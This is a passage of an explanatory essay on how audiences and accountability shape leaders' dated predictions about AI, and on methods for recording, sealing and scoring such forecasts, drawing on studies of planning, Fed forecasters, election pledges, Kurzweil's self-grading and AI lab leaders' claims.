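Pezzo and colleagues also led half the participants to believe that they had finished an earlier task late. The researchers thought this might make people promise more the next time, especially face to face. It had no significant effect on the bias, whether people answered face to face or anonymously. But with 85 people split into four groups, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect, so it is weak evidence about leaders who name a new date after missing an old one.

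The head of a laboratory speaks to a much larger audience than one familiar experimenter, usually about projects that take years. Laboratory heads also have power over others, which seems to affect predictions by itself. In *How Long Will It Take?*, Weick and Guinote told some of 20 students at the University of Kent that their opinions would count for half of a decision about compulsory coursework for future students. They told the rest that their opinions would have no effect. All 20 then predicted when they would finish their own next assignment.

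| | Predicted finish | Actual finish | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students with power | 4.9 days before the deadline | 2.5 days before | 2.5 days |
| Other students | 2.7 days before the deadline | 1.3 days before | 1.4 days |

These figures are averages across the assignment's first draft, final version and submission. The students with power finished more than a day earlier than the others but missed their own predictions by 76% more, so their predictions were less useful to anyone who had to plan around the date. The sample was only twenty students, and those with power may have had easier or harder assignments. But three further studies by Weick and Guinote also found that power made predictions more optimistic and less accurate.

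Nobody seems to have repeated Pezzo and colleagues' experiment exactly. The closest study is in *Overconfidence* (Amirkhanyan, Krawczyk and colleagues, 2023). The researchers asked 347 school and university students in Warsaw how long they could hold a weight at arm's length, and then timed them. They randomly chose whose predictions to announce by name, usually to the student's gym class. On average the students predicted 49.7 seconds and lasted 50.2. Announcing the predictions had no reliable effect on overconfidence or on how long people held the weight.

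The two studies compared different things, so the different results don't necessarily mean a failure to replicate. In Warsaw, the experimenter heard even the secret predictions, which put the secret group in roughly the position of Pezzo's spoken group. Amirkhanyan and colleagues acknowledge that their secret condition may have been "public enough". Their result suggests that a larger audience adds little once one person is listening, but it doesn't show that the first listener has no effect. Also, holding a weight for a minute is a test of strength, with little room for the forgotten steps and interruptions that make people finish projects late.

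If the first listener affects an estimate more than any later one, leaders are already performing to some degree when they talk to an interviewer off the record. The interviewer then shouldn't hear a leader's private estimate at the time the leader gives it.

The Warsaw study also tested a reward for accuracy. Half the students knew that a closer prediction would earn more money for a charity they had chosen. Their predictions rose by about 12 seconds and their performance by about 4, but the predictions were no more accurate. This is a weak test of incentives, because the students didn't know the exact formula and only one of the 347 would win the money. But it suggests that people don't necessarily become more careful because someone will check.

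An audience can also lead people to give lower estimates. Amirkhanyan and colleagues cite two older studies in which female college students predicted lower grades in public than in private, although their actual grades did not differ significantly from men's. They also cite evidence that consultants who advise clients are more overconfident than people deciding for themselves. The effect depends on which answer the audience rewards. Investors may reward a chief executive for giving an early date, while a minister who gives the same date may only alarm colleagues.

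### When accountability helps

Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed the experiments on accountability in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999). They concluded that people think more self-critically when they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to justify it to an audience whose views they don't know. The audience should also be well informed, want accuracy, care how people reached their answer and have a legitimate reason to ask. People who know what the audience thinks tend to shift toward that view. Those who have already committed themselves tend to focus on defending what they said.

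The Canadian intelligence analysts described earlier wrote for sceptical readers, under conditions close to the helpful ones. A chief executive at a product launch is in nearly the opposite position, because the audience's hopes are obvious and a date is often already public. An interviewer can create some of the helpful conditions by announcing, before the first estimate, that two technical experts will question the leader about the reasons for it. The interviewer should choose experts whose own estimates the leader doesn't know.

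People who defend an old estimate may still change it, but by too little. Tillmann (2011), in *Reputation and Forecast Revisions*, looked for this in the individual forecasts of US Federal Open Market Committee members from 1992 to 2000. Each July, the members forecast inflation, growth and unemployment for the end of the following year, then revised their forecasts in February and again the next July.

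Tillmann compared the size of each revision with the error that remained. Suppose a member raises an inflation forecast from 2% to 3%, and inflation turns out to be 3.2%. The revision was in the right direction but too small. If that happens regularly, the members are under-revising, and a reader who sees one increase can expect that another is needed. If inflation regularly turns out to be 2.5% after such a revision, they are over-revising.

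Concern for reputation can lead forecasters to make either small revisions or bold ones. A forecaster with excellent information should need little correction, so someone who wants to look well informed may revise only slightly. But a bold revision can also impress people because it suggests that the forecaster has just learned something important.

In 1994, the Federal Reserve began publishing transcripts of the committee's meetings after a five-year delay, along with brief explanations of its policy decisions. Tillmann estimated how members' July forecast revisions changed. Before 1994, when members raised their inflation forecasts by one percentage point, they went too far by about 0.49 points on average. Afterwards, they fell short by about 0.21 points. Their growth revisions were about the right size before 1994 and fell short by about 0.32 points per point of revision afterwards. Unemployment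 forecasts don't fit this pattern, because members revised them too little before 1994 but not afterwards.

So members did become more reluctant to revise two of the three forecasts late in the process, but their revisions didn't always become less accurate. The later inflation revisions were closer to the right size than the earlier ones, and only the growth revisions were further from it.

The evidence is also limited because Tillmann had only two years of forecasts from before the change. Every member was predicting the same inflation rate, so one surprising year could account for much of the difference. The committee kept individual forecasts secret for about ten years both before and after 1994, so the study can't show what happens when a forecast appears beside its author's name. It does suggest that people may change their behaviour even when publication is distant and indirect. Tillmann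 also cites a 2008 study by Meade and Stasavage, which found that members became less likely to voice dissent in meetings under the new rules.

The February revisions may be more relevant to AI. With most of a year left before the outcome, members changed their forecasts too much. Tillmann suggests that the greater uncertainty made bold revisions safer for them. Such revisions are even safer for a leader forecasting an event several years away, so a large change of date need not reflect equally strong evidence. When repeating an old question, the interviewer shouldn't mention the old answer until the leader has given a new one.

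Economists have also compared forecasters who sign their forecasts with those who don't. Owen Lamont studied a survey in Business Week, which prints each economist's name, and found that forecasters made more extreme predictions as they gained experience. Tom Stark of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia tested for the same pattern in the bank's Survey of Professional Forecasters, which publishes individual answers without names, and got results that contradicted Lamont's. One plausible reason is that an established economist can gain publicity from an unusual forecast only if people know whose it is. But the surveys differ in other ways, and neither economist randomly assigned forecasters to sign or stay anonymous.

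### Whether a public date speeds up the work

A less accurate date might still be worth having if it got the work done sooner. In four experiments, Buehler, Peetz and Griffin (2010, *Finishing on time*) led people to predict an early or a late finish, then recorded when they started or finished. People who had predicted an earlier finish did finish earlier if the task took one continuous session, but the prediction made no difference if it took several. The researchers concluded that a prediction helps people get started, but that its influence fades over a long project.

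AI research takes many sessions, so these results give little reason to think that naming 2029 as the date for AGI will bring it closer. An announced date may do more for work that a team can finish in one session, such as preparing a demonstration for next week. However, the experiments tested predicting an early date, not announcing one. An announcement adds pressure from other people, which might last longer than the initial burst of effort.

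Evidence on deadlines is mixed too. A shorter deadline made Buehler's students finish their computer assignment sooner. But *Replication of “Procrastination, Deadlines, and Performance”* (2026) repeated, with adult participants, an influential experiment by Ariely and Wertenbroch on whether deadlines reduce procrastination, and did not reproduce the original result.

Leaders also have reason to keep a public commitment because they can lose votes, customers or their job if they break it. Political scientists call the loss of support from the public at home an audience cost. It helps explain why people believe public commitments more than private ones. However, a leader who expects that loss will also consider it when choosing the date.

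Suppose two leaders both think that a system has a 50% chance of existing by the end of 2029 and an 80% chance by the end of 2032. One runs a start-up that needs attention and would suffer little from missing the date, so he announces 2029. The other is a minister who would have to resign after a miss, so she announces 2032. Their dates differ by three years although their beliefs are the same. A harsher penalty for missing would make announced dates safer to rely on, but a worse guide to when the speakers think the system is as likely as not to exist. The interviewer can avoid this confusion by asking both leaders for a probability for each year.

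The strongest argument for going on record is that an estimate can't be scored unless someone wrote it down, and this doesn't depend on any of these experiments. Hassabis had publicly given even odds a year before Davos, so Beddoes could ask him there whether he stood by them. If he had told her privately and neither had kept a note, they would have had to rely on memory, which tends to bring old predictions closer to what has happened since. But an estimate can be recorded without being made public at the time, which leaves room for arrangements that reduce the pressure of an audience.

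### Channels for going on record

The table compares five ways officials and executives can confirm an estimate. The entries in the last column are inferences from each audience's incentives, not experimental results.

| Channel | What it pins down | What it usually leaves open | Likely direction of shading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interview | The exact words, if the interviewer publishes the recording | The probability, unless the interviewer asks | Toward a date that makes a headline |
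| Company livestream | The exact words and the time | The definition, since follow-up questions are rare | Toward what staff and investors hope for |
| Legislative hearing | The exact words, in an official record | The definition and the probability | Toward the law the speaker wants |
| Written parliamentary question | The full question and an approved answer | Often the date itself, since the reply can avoid it | Toward caution and existing policy |
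| Named survey | The event, the deadline and the probability | The reasons and conditions | Toward rivals' answers, or away from them to stand out |

An interview allows the most follow-up questions, but readers may see only a paraphrase of the answer, as with Hassabis's estimate of two to three years. Altman gave his March 2028 date on a livestream that anyone can replay, but it was still unclear whether he meant the date as a goal or a prediction.

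A hearing produces a reliable transcript, and the questioners don't work for the witness's company. In June 2025, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told a committee of the US House of Representatives that he expected extremely powerful AI systems within about 18 months and truly transformative technology by the end of 2026. He was arguing for federal action, which an early date made more urgent.

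That deadline is now less than three months away and is clear enough, but "truly transformative" is vague, and Clark gave no probability. Someone who thinks AI has already transformed software engineering could call the prediction correct, while someone who expected it to transform the whole economy could call it wrong. A legislator could have cleared up most of this by asking two more questions: "What would we have to see on 1 January 2027 for you to say you were wrong?" and "How likely is that, from 0 to 100%?"

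Legislators often have only a few minutes each to question a witness, and may prefer to spend them on something more dramatic. In the US Congress, they can send the witness written questions after the hearing, which gives them room for a full definition. Lawyers and policy staff will probably write the answer, so it should state who produced the probability. Written parliamentary questions, as in the UK, go to ministers rather than company heads. They suit questions such as what date the government assumes in its planning, which a minister can answer without claiming to know when AGI will arrive.

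A named survey gets the most specific answers, because everyone responds to the same question with a number. It is also the only one of the five that makes leaders' answers directly comparable. But leaders who see one another's names may think as much about their rank among rivals as about the event.

### A private estimate first

A leader can write down an estimate in private and confirm it in public later, but should write it down before discussing the question with staff, as well as before the interview. *Is your time always running out?* (Jarrett, 2005) reports on two studies in which Roger Buehler and his colleagues followed hundreds of business students and found that groups were even more optimistic about finishing times than individuals. A planning meeting may therefore make a leader's estimate less accurate before any journalist hears it.

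The private answer must also be hidden from the interviewer. The leader can write the figures on a form, seal it and hand it to a third party, then answer the same question aloud. Suppose the leader writes a 35% chance by the end of 2029 but says 50% aloud. The 15-point difference roughly measures the effect of having a listener, although part of it may come from thinking about the question twice.

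A leader who knows that someone will later compare the two answers has a reason to make them match. One solution is to keep the first answer anonymous, so that no one can match it to the leader's second. An organiser could ask 20 leaders for an anonymous estimate and, a week later, a named one. If the anonymous estimates averaged 30% and the named ones 45%, readers would learn roughly how much answering by name raised the estimates, but not who had exaggerated. With only three leaders, readers could probably guess who had, so this works best for a large survey.

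### Sealed estimates and delayed names

Sealing an estimate keeps it secret at first but lets people check it later. A reader commenting on the LessWrong page *planning fallacy* asked whether any researchers had tried keeping people's forecasts in an envelope until the work was done, to remove social pressure. There seems to be no published test of this, so the case for sealing rests on Pezzo and colleagues' results with anonymous predictions. A sealed estimate isn't fully anonymous, though, because its author knows that people will eventually read it.

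A notary can hold the envelope, or the leader can publish a cryptographic hash, which is a short code computed from the text. Changing a single character of the text produces a completely different code. When the leader later reveals the text, anyone can recompute the code and confirm that it matches. The text needs a long string of random characters at the end. Otherwise a reader could work out the estimate by trying the same sentence with every percentage from 0 to 100 until the codes matched.

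The opening date has to be fixed in advance. If leaders can choose when to open their envelopes, the public will mostly see the estimates that turned out right. Leaders should also announce whenever they seal an estimate, since someone who secretly seals ten different dates can later produce the one that came true. For the model question, the envelope could open on 30 June 2030, the last day the panel can decide the outcome.

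This design lets a leader separate a target from a forecast. Altman, for example, could keep March 2028 as OpenAI's public goal and seal his actual probability of meeting it. His staff would still have their deadline, and readers would eventually have a forecast to score. A company's lawyers may object, because a sealed estimate of 20% could help investors argue that the leader never believed a confident public statement. The objection is understandable, but it is strongest where the private and public numbers differ most.

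A legislator who has to vote this year can't wait until 2030, so the organiser can publish the range and median of a group's estimates at once and release the names later. The Federal Open Market Committee waits about ten years to release names, which is too long for a question about 2029, so the organiser should release them with the result. The 1994 change is a reason to expect that participants will still shade their estimates somewhat, since committee members seem to have reacted to transcripts that nobody would read for five years.

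### Reading the words back

If a leader is willing to confirm an estimate immediately, the interviewer should read the exact wording back and ask the leader to approve it. Approval prevents later disputes about whether the estimate was a forecast, a target or a commitment, and whether the number was the leader's own or a summary the leader didn't correct.

It also gives the leader a chance to soften the answer. The interviewer should agree on a rule beforehand: the leader may correct a misunderstanding, but if the number changes, the interviewer will record both versions with the time and the reason for the change. Staff may check the wording but shouldn't supply a different probability. The interviewer can then read out a statement like this one:

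> I have written down that you see a 45% chance that the answer to my question will be yes by 23:59 UTC on 31 December 2029. This is your personal forecast, not your company's target or a promise to make it happen. The 45% already allows for new laws, pauses and anything else that could delay the event. Is that right, and may I publish it today, in these words and under your name?

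## Recording and scoring dated statements

Once a leader approves wording like that, the scorer has little to do but wait for the outcome. But most dated statements come from podcasts, hearings and product launches, where nobody agreed on the event, the deadline or the probability beforehand. The scorer has to fill in whatever is missing, and those choices can easily make the speaker look better or worse.

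### From speech to record

The record should start with the exact words and their date, copied from a recording or transcript. News reports aren't reliable enough, even for written forecasts. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, complained that recent articles about their forecast dates contained substantial errors.

Hedges belong in the record because they can change the grade. *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019*, a call for volunteers to grade the futurist Ray Kurzweil's forecasts, gave graders the example of a major pandemic. A prediction of one "in 2018" would be false or weakly false, but a prediction of one "around 2018" would be true or weakly true.

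The scorer then decides whether the statement is a forecast, a target or a commitment. Targets are the hardest to classify, because most come with a plan. Armstrong and Sotala, who sorted AI predictions into types, treat a plan as a prediction that it will succeed if someone carries it out. The scorer can check that prediction, but it has no probability attached, so the scorer should grade a target as met or missed and leave it out of the speaker's Brier score. The table shows a record for an invented remark.

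| Part of the record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Exact words | "I think AI will probably do most of our engineering by the end of next year" |
| Date and source | 7 October 2026, conference talk, saved recording |
| Hedges | "I think", "probably", "most" |
| Type | Forecast |
| Probability | None given; the scorer tries 55% and 85% |
| Event | AI completes over half of the company's engineering tasks without human help |
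| Deadline | 31 December 2027 |
| Evidence | Company figures that an outside auditor has checked |

The scorer should write the resolution criteria before looking at the outcome. Otherwise, the criteria may not test what the forecaster predicted. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would do better than them within five years. AI Forecast Ledger's public scorecard, *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), marks this as a miss because the number of US radiologists rose by 17.3% between 2014 and 2023. That increase doesn't show whether deep learning did better than radiologists within five years.

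Hinton's advice now looks bad, but hospitals could keep hiring radiologists even if software read scans better than they did. A criterion taken from his words would have compared the error rates of software and radiologists on scans. The claim was entered in the ledger in June 2026, five years after the deadline, when it was widely known that radiologists still had jobs. For old statements, a scorer can ask someone unfamiliar with the subject to write the criteria from the wording alone.

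Two people should then grade the statement separately and publish their reasons, with a third to settle disagreements. The ledger does much of this well. It publishes its criteria, evidence and history of changes, and has two AI models check each verdict blind. Both models agreed with the verdict on Hinton, but they were applying the ledger's criterion, so their agreement doesn't show that the criterion tests the right thing.

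### Grades from research on election pledges

Political scientists have been checking dated promises for decades. The largest comparison, *The Fulfillment of Parties' Election Pledges* (Thomson, Royed and colleagues, 2016), covers 18,743 pledges from 12 countries in its manuscript version. It counts a statement as a pledge only if evidence could show whether the party did what it said. Saying "we support" a particular tax cut counts, but a firm promise to ensure "respect for families" does not. It grades each pledge as fully, partially or not fulfilled.

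To test the grades, the researchers picked 40 pledges at random. A specialist on each country collected the evidence and passed it on without revealing a verdict, and seven researchers graded every pledge independently. On average, two graders agreed 93% of the time. They would have agreed about a third of the time if they had picked among the three grades at random.

Researchers agreed less about what counted as a pledge. Nine researchers read part of a Canadian party's 2008 manifesto and between them marked 99 statements as pledges. On average, two researchers both marked only 74% of the 99. Two people compiling the same AI leader's record would probably differ at least as much, since interviews are less orderly than manifestos. The 93% agreement on grading is a best case, because all seven researchers worked from the same evidence, while scorers who searched for their own would find different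 things.

Politicians keep more promises than most people think. Parties that entered government at least partly fulfilled 59% of 8,547 pledges, and British governments, all single-party majorities, did so for 86% of theirs. Yet in 31 of 33 countries in an international survey, more people disagreed than agreed that members of parliament try to keep their promises. The published version of the pledge study, which Thomson and colleagues summarised in 2017, covers over 20,000 pledges and reaches the same conclusion.

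Some of those pledges were easy to keep. Of the 8,547, 755 were promises to leave things as they were, and governments kept 89% of these. Without them, the overall rate falls to 56%. German opposition parties also saw 45% of their pledges at least partly fulfilled, so some pledges would have come true whoever won. A scorer who credits a leader with every promise that comes true will therefore give too much credit.

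A coalition party's odds of fulfilling a pledge were about a third of those for a party governing alone with a majority. If a minister promises an AI law by 2028, 55–60% is a reasonable starting estimate, which should be higher if the minister's party governs alone and lower if it needs partners. But the researchers judged pledges over a government's whole term, so their rates are probably too generous for a promise with an earlier deadline. The rates don't apply to forecasts, such as when AGI will arrive, because a minister can't bring about that outcome the way they can pass a law.

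The three grades suit commitments and targets, because partly meeting one may still be worth something. Forecasts that give a probability are easier to score if the question has a yes-or-no answer.

### Scoring a timeline before the event

A scorer doesn't have to wait for AGI to compare people who forecast it, because each deadline that passes is evidence. Suppose one person gave an event a 90% chance of happening by the end of 2025, another gave it 5%, and it didn't happen. Their Brier scores for that deadline are 0.81 and 0.0025. The scorer can also compare how likely each of them thought the actual outcome was. The first gave "not by the end of 2025" a 10% chance and the second gave it 95%, so the odds favour the second by 95 to 10, or 9.5 to 1. In general, if the two probabilities are p and q and the event doesn't happen, the odds in favour of the person who said q are

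(1 − q) / (1 − p).

If one of the two forecasts must be right, a listener who had trusted them equally should now give the second about a 90% chance of being right.

Most leaders who give a date give no probability, which makes the comparison much weaker. If the first person had said only "by 2025" and meant even odds, the ratio would be 0.95 to 0.5, or 1.9 to 1. A scorer should publish the result for several plausible readings of a statement, not just the one that makes the leader look worst.

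Later deadlines need some care. Suppose the two people had also given figures for later years.

| | By end of 2025 | By end of 2026 | By end of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First forecaster | 90% | 95% | 99% |
| Second forecaster | 5% | 10% | 30% |

If 2026 also ends without the event, the odds become 90 to 5, or 18 to 1. Multiplying 18 by the earlier 9.5 would be wrong because the 18 already accounts for the event not happening by the end of 2025. Each deadline can have its own Brier score, but two misses on the same event are far from independent.

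If the event happens in 2027 or 2028, the first forecaster had given those two years 99 − 95 = 4%, and the second had given them 20%. The odds still favour the second, but only by 5 to 1. The comparison would reverse if the second had said 11% by the end of 2028 instead of 30%. Those years would then have had 1%, and the odds would favour the first by 4 to 1. Until the event happens, the best score goes to whoever says it never will, so a scorer should label any comparison made before then as provisional.

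### How little a short record proves

A well-calibrated person who makes ten forecasts at 90% confidence has about a 7% chance of getting seven or fewer right and looking overconfident by bad luck. The opposite error, in which an overconfident person looks well calibrated, is more common. Someone whose 90% forecasts come true only 70% of the time has a 38% chance of getting at least eight of the ten right.

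| Result | Well calibrated (90% come true) | Overconfident (70% come true) |
|---|---|---|
| 7 or fewer right out of 10 | 7% | 62% |
| 40 or fewer right out of 50 | 2.5% | 96% |

Fifty forecasts separate the two people well, but hardly any leader has made fifty scorable forecasts that have come due. The arithmetic also holds only if the forecasts are independent. A leader who predicts that AI will soon write most code, run companies and discover drugs may be repeating a single bet on fast progress. In the comments on Armstrong's *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), a reader gave the extreme case of someone who makes 1,000 predictions about computer performance in consecutive minutes. Nearly all of those predictions would come true or fail together.

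Short records are weak evidence of how well calibrated someone is, but they are still useful for comparing a leader's forecasts with someone else's on the same questions, since both face the same surprises.

### Testing for a receding date

Critics often say that AGI is always the same number of years away. A scorer can test this for one speaker by plotting each predicted date against the date of the statement and fitting a straight line.

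| Slope of the line | What it means |
|---|---|
| Below 0 | The predicted date is moving earlier |
| 0 | The speaker is keeping to the same date |
| Between 0 and 1 | The date is slipping, but the event is getting closer |
| 1 | The event stays equally far off |
| Above 1 | The event is getting further away |

Kurzweil is an example of the last kind. In 2001 he predicted that within ten years people's remaining life expectancy would be growing by more than a year every year. Dan Luu, a programmer who has graded many futurists, found that by 2016 Kurzweil had moved the date to 2029. The date slipped 18 years in 15 years, a slope of 1.2.

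Some dates move earlier. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 after about three months, although the group's dates had moved later during 2025. Two points can therefore give almost any slope, so the scorer needs several statements about the same event over several years. Hassabis's first and last estimates since January 2025 imply a slope of about 0.14, but he gave much later dates in between.

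An honest forecaster can produce a slope near 1, which looks damning, without changing any opinions. In October 2026, the leader in the earlier worked example gave even odds by the end of 2029 and 90% by the end of 2036. Suppose 2029 ends without the event and the leader has learned nothing else. Those figures imply a yearly chance of about 20%, which gives the event even odds of happening within the next three years, so the new median is the end of 2032. The median has moved three years in a little over three years, a slope of about 0.94.

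This happens because a scorer can only plot a line like this while the event hasn't happened, and each year without it rules out the early dates. The leader had allowed for this by giving a range that extended to 2036. Someone who had said "2029, plus or minus a year" and was still saying "three years away" in 2031 would have moved to 2034, outside their original range. The scorer should count a later date against the speaker only if it falls outside the earlier range.

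### Marking one's own work

Kurzweil is also the best-documented case of a forecaster who graded himself. In a 1999 book he made 147 predictions for 2009. In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) rated 115 of them entirely correct and another 12 "essentially correct", which together make up 86%. He rated 17 partially correct and three wrong.

Armstrong split the same book's predictions into 172 statements and asked nine volunteers to grade them on a five-point scale from true to false. A separate group of volunteers on the site Youtopia graded them too. Luu graded a different selection, a Wikipedia list that a popular article had cited as proof of Kurzweil's accuracy.

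| Grader | Rated true or mostly true |
|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 86% |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 42% |
| Youtopia volunteers | 30% |
| Luu, using the Wikipedia list | 7% |

Much of the gap comes from how generously each grader interpreted the wording. Kurzweil had predicted that computers would be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry", and he counted devices carried in shirt pockets, which most people would not call embedded. He also defended some predictions as essentially correct because they were only a few years from coming true, arguing that he had made them for decades rather than single years. A reader commenting on *Kurzweil's predictions*, an earlier assessment on the forum LessWrong, found that Kurzweil had resolved nearly every ambiguous clause in his own favour.

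Outside graders also make mistakes. They may not know that a product exists, or may enjoy proving a famous person wrong. Kurzweil objected, with some justification, that one critic had listed three of his successes and five supposed failures and left out nearly everything else. The score also depends on how a grader divides the text into predictions. Kurzweil predicted intelligent roads for long-distance travel and added that local roads would still be mostly conventional. One volunteer marked the first half false and the second half true. That is a 50% success rate if the halves count as two predictions, but a failure if they count as one.

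Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 allow a rough test of whether his own grade of 86% or the outsiders' 42% for 2009 was more useful. Slashdot reports that 34 volunteers judged 24% of the 2019 predictions true or weakly true and 67% false or weakly false. The outsiders' grade was a better guide, though still too high. Armstrong nevertheless thought Kurzweil an acceptable forecaster, because many of the predictions were specific enough that they would rarely have come true by chance, but he thought Kurzweil's self-assessment was very poor.

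The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, also grades its own predictions, but it writes them to be graded. Each edition ends with about ten predictions for the next twelve months, and the next edition marks each one and gives a reason for the verdict. The report claims 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses from 69 predictions. It counts a partial hit as half a hit, for a score of 57%. The score would be 48% if partial hits counted as misses and 67% if they counted as full hits.

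The partials therefore account for 19 percentage points, and graders have the most discretion over them. The report advises readers to treat them "with appropriate suspicion". Of the 59 forecasts in the editions up to 2024, 8 got a partial, compared with 5 of the 10 in the 2025 edition. The newer forecasts may have come closer, or the graders may have become more lenient. An independent grader could settle this from the published reasons.

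One of those partial scores also seems premature. The State of AI Report did not score a forecast about opposition to data centres as a full hit because the forecast also included an effect on the 2026 election results. The US midterm elections are not until November 2026, so the forecast should probably have stayed open.

The report counts a prediction as a miss if the event doesn't happen on time. In 2018 it predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip firms would become an explicit part of the US-China trade war, and a year later it marked this as a miss. By 2022 chips were at the centre of US export controls, and Kurzweil would presumably have called the prediction essentially correct. But a company that had moved its suppliers in 2018 because of the forecast would have paid for the change years early, so the stricter rule is better for anyone whose decisions depend on timing.

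None of these grades measures calibration, because the forecasts came without probabilities. A 48% hit rate would be excellent if everyone else had given the events a 10% chance, but poor if they had given them 90%. The breakdown by subject is even weaker evidence, because only four of the forecasts up to 2024 were about geopolitics. The report scored 75% on industry and 38% on geopolitics for that period, but one more hit in place of a miss would have raised the geopolitics score to 63%.

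### Grading by pace

A hit-or-miss grade does not record how late an event was. *AI 2027*, the scenario that AI Futures published in April 2025, had the leading company reaching a valuation of $500 billion in June 2025. OpenAI was worth $300 billion in April and reached $500 billion in October. This would be graded a miss, just as it would if the valuation had never risen. Measured by pace, the rise took six months instead of two, which is about a third of the scenario's speed.

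AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) graded all the numerical predictions by pace and found that progress was running at roughly 65% of the scenario's speed. This pace can also be used to estimate new dates for later events. An event that the scenario placed in January 2027, 21 months after publication, would take 21/0.65, or about 32 months, and happen in December 2027. The group applied the same reasoning to the scenario's rapid takeoff to superintelligence, which fills the whole of 2027, and estimated that it would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. It then moved the takeoff later still because it expected computing power and staff to grow more slowly.

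The 65% depends heavily on how the graders averaged. They averaged within categories first, because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power and would otherwise have dominated the result. Averaging the individual predictions instead gives 75%, and their median is 84%. The graders' reason for preferring the lower figure is sensible, and it is reassuring that they chose a figure that makes their own scenario look worse.

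One prediction received two very different scores because the graph the group originally published contained an error. Progress on the length of coding tasks that AI can complete was 1.04 times as fast as a central forecast from the group's April 2025 model, but only 0.66 times as fast as the original graph predicted. A scorer should use the original graph, since readers relied on it, and mention the corrected version beside it.

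In August 2026, AI Futures Project raised this figure to the 70–90% mentioned earlier. Part of the rise may come from the group dropping some old predictions, including those about benchmarks for mid-2025. Progress on one of these had been among the slowest. The scenario expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. The group would need to grade the same list both times to show how much progress had sped up, though there are good reasons to retire a prediction once its date has passed.

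Pace also assumes that the world is following the scenario's route, only faster or slower, so it can't represent an event that never happens. The scenario had China merging its AI projects and giving priority to computing power by mid-2026, and the group concedes that this "has not yet happened". A multiplier can't express that miss, so the group graded it separately in words. Pace works best for scoring a leader's statements about quantities, such as revenue or benchmark scores. Statements about events are better graded as hits or misses.

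### Choosing which statements to score

Even perfectly graded statements give a misleading record if the grader chose them badly. AI Forecast Ledger logs what it calls the "loudest" public predictions about AI. By August 2026 it had 12, of which five had come due and one had come true. That 20% success rate applies only to the kind of bold forecast the ledger selects, not to AI forecasts in general.

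A ledger of forecasts can mislead even if every verdict in it is correct, because the result depends on which forecasts are included. Suppose a leader makes 40 dated forecasts and 28 come true, a rate of 70%. If the ledger includes only the ten most striking, perhaps three of those came true, and readers would think the leader is usually wrong. The leader's own company could pick ten others and report a perfect record.

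Timing makes this worse because bold forecasts with short deadlines fail first, while a sceptic who says something won't happen for ten years can't be proved right until the ten years are over. The ledger still lists the AI researcher Yann LeCun's forecast that human-level AI is a decade away as pending. A new ledger will therefore contain more settled failures by optimists than settled successes by sceptics, even if both groups forecast equally well.

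The ledger's single hit has a different problem. It comes from a bet by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The bet suggests he thought this more likely than his opponent did, but not that he expected it to happen.

Surveys avoid most of these problems because they fix the questions before the results are known. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analyses forecasts from one such survey. Respondents predicted a top score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of 2025, and the best model got 81%.

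Leaders who won't answer surveys still make statements that a scorer can collect by a fixed rule. The rule might cover every dated claim about AI capabilities that the heads of five named laboratories make during 2027 in hearings, company posts and full-length interviews. The scorer would log each claim within a week, including the unremarkable ones, and count a repeated forecast only once.

Claims whose deadlines haven't passed should stay on the list as open. *Situational Awareness: a two-year scorecard*, which grades a 2024 essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, leaves his forecast of AGI by 2027 open. Grading early is risky because some trends move fast. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI's annualised revenue rose from $13 billion to over $40 billion in the year to August 2026, so a revenue forecast that looked far too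 high in January could have come true by summer. Alongside the scores, the scorer should publish how many statements the search found, how many were too vague to grade and how many are still open.

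## AI lab leaders' dated predictions checked against events

The predictions below can show how far off particular dates were, and why people who agree about what happened may disagree about whether a prediction came true. Because these predictions are famous, they aren't a reliable measure of how often AI lab leaders are right.

### Amodei on 90% of code

In March 2025, when an interviewer asked how AI would affect jobs, Dario Amodei said he thought AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code" in three to six months. In twelve months, he added, "we may be in a world" where AI was writing "essentially all of the code". The quotations are from the Council on Foreign Relations' official transcript, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025).

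The first prediction could still prove false because "I think" is only a mild hedge, but the second couldn't because it says only what "may" happen. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examined both statements later that year. Its *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* notes that people often misquote the second as something Amodei expected to happen.

Both statements were forecasts rather than targets, although Anthropic had some influence over the outcome through its coding tool, Claude Code, which it had released as a preview the month before. Amodei said programmers would still have to decide what an app should do and whether its design was secure, and that this would make them more productive until AI learned to do those things too. He wasn't predicting that nine in ten programmers would soon lose their jobs.

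The six months ended on 10 September 2025. That month, Amodei said that Claude was writing "70, 80, 90%" of the code at Anthropic. He complained that people thought his prediction had failed because the company hadn't fired 90% of its engineers. In October he told Marc Benioff, Salesforce's chief executive, that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and at a number of companies it worked with. When Benioff asked whether he meant 90% of all the code at Anthropic, Amodei said this was true "on many teams", but "not uniformly". Many journalists reported only the "absolutely true" answer.

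Redwood Research concluded that the prediction had probably failed even if it applied only to Anthropic. It estimated that AI wrote about half of the lines that Anthropic's staff merged into a shared codebase, and around 90% on a minority of teams. The share was probably closer to 90% if all useful code counted, including scripts used once and thrown away. These estimates rest partly on private conversations with Anthropic employees, so outsiders can't check them.

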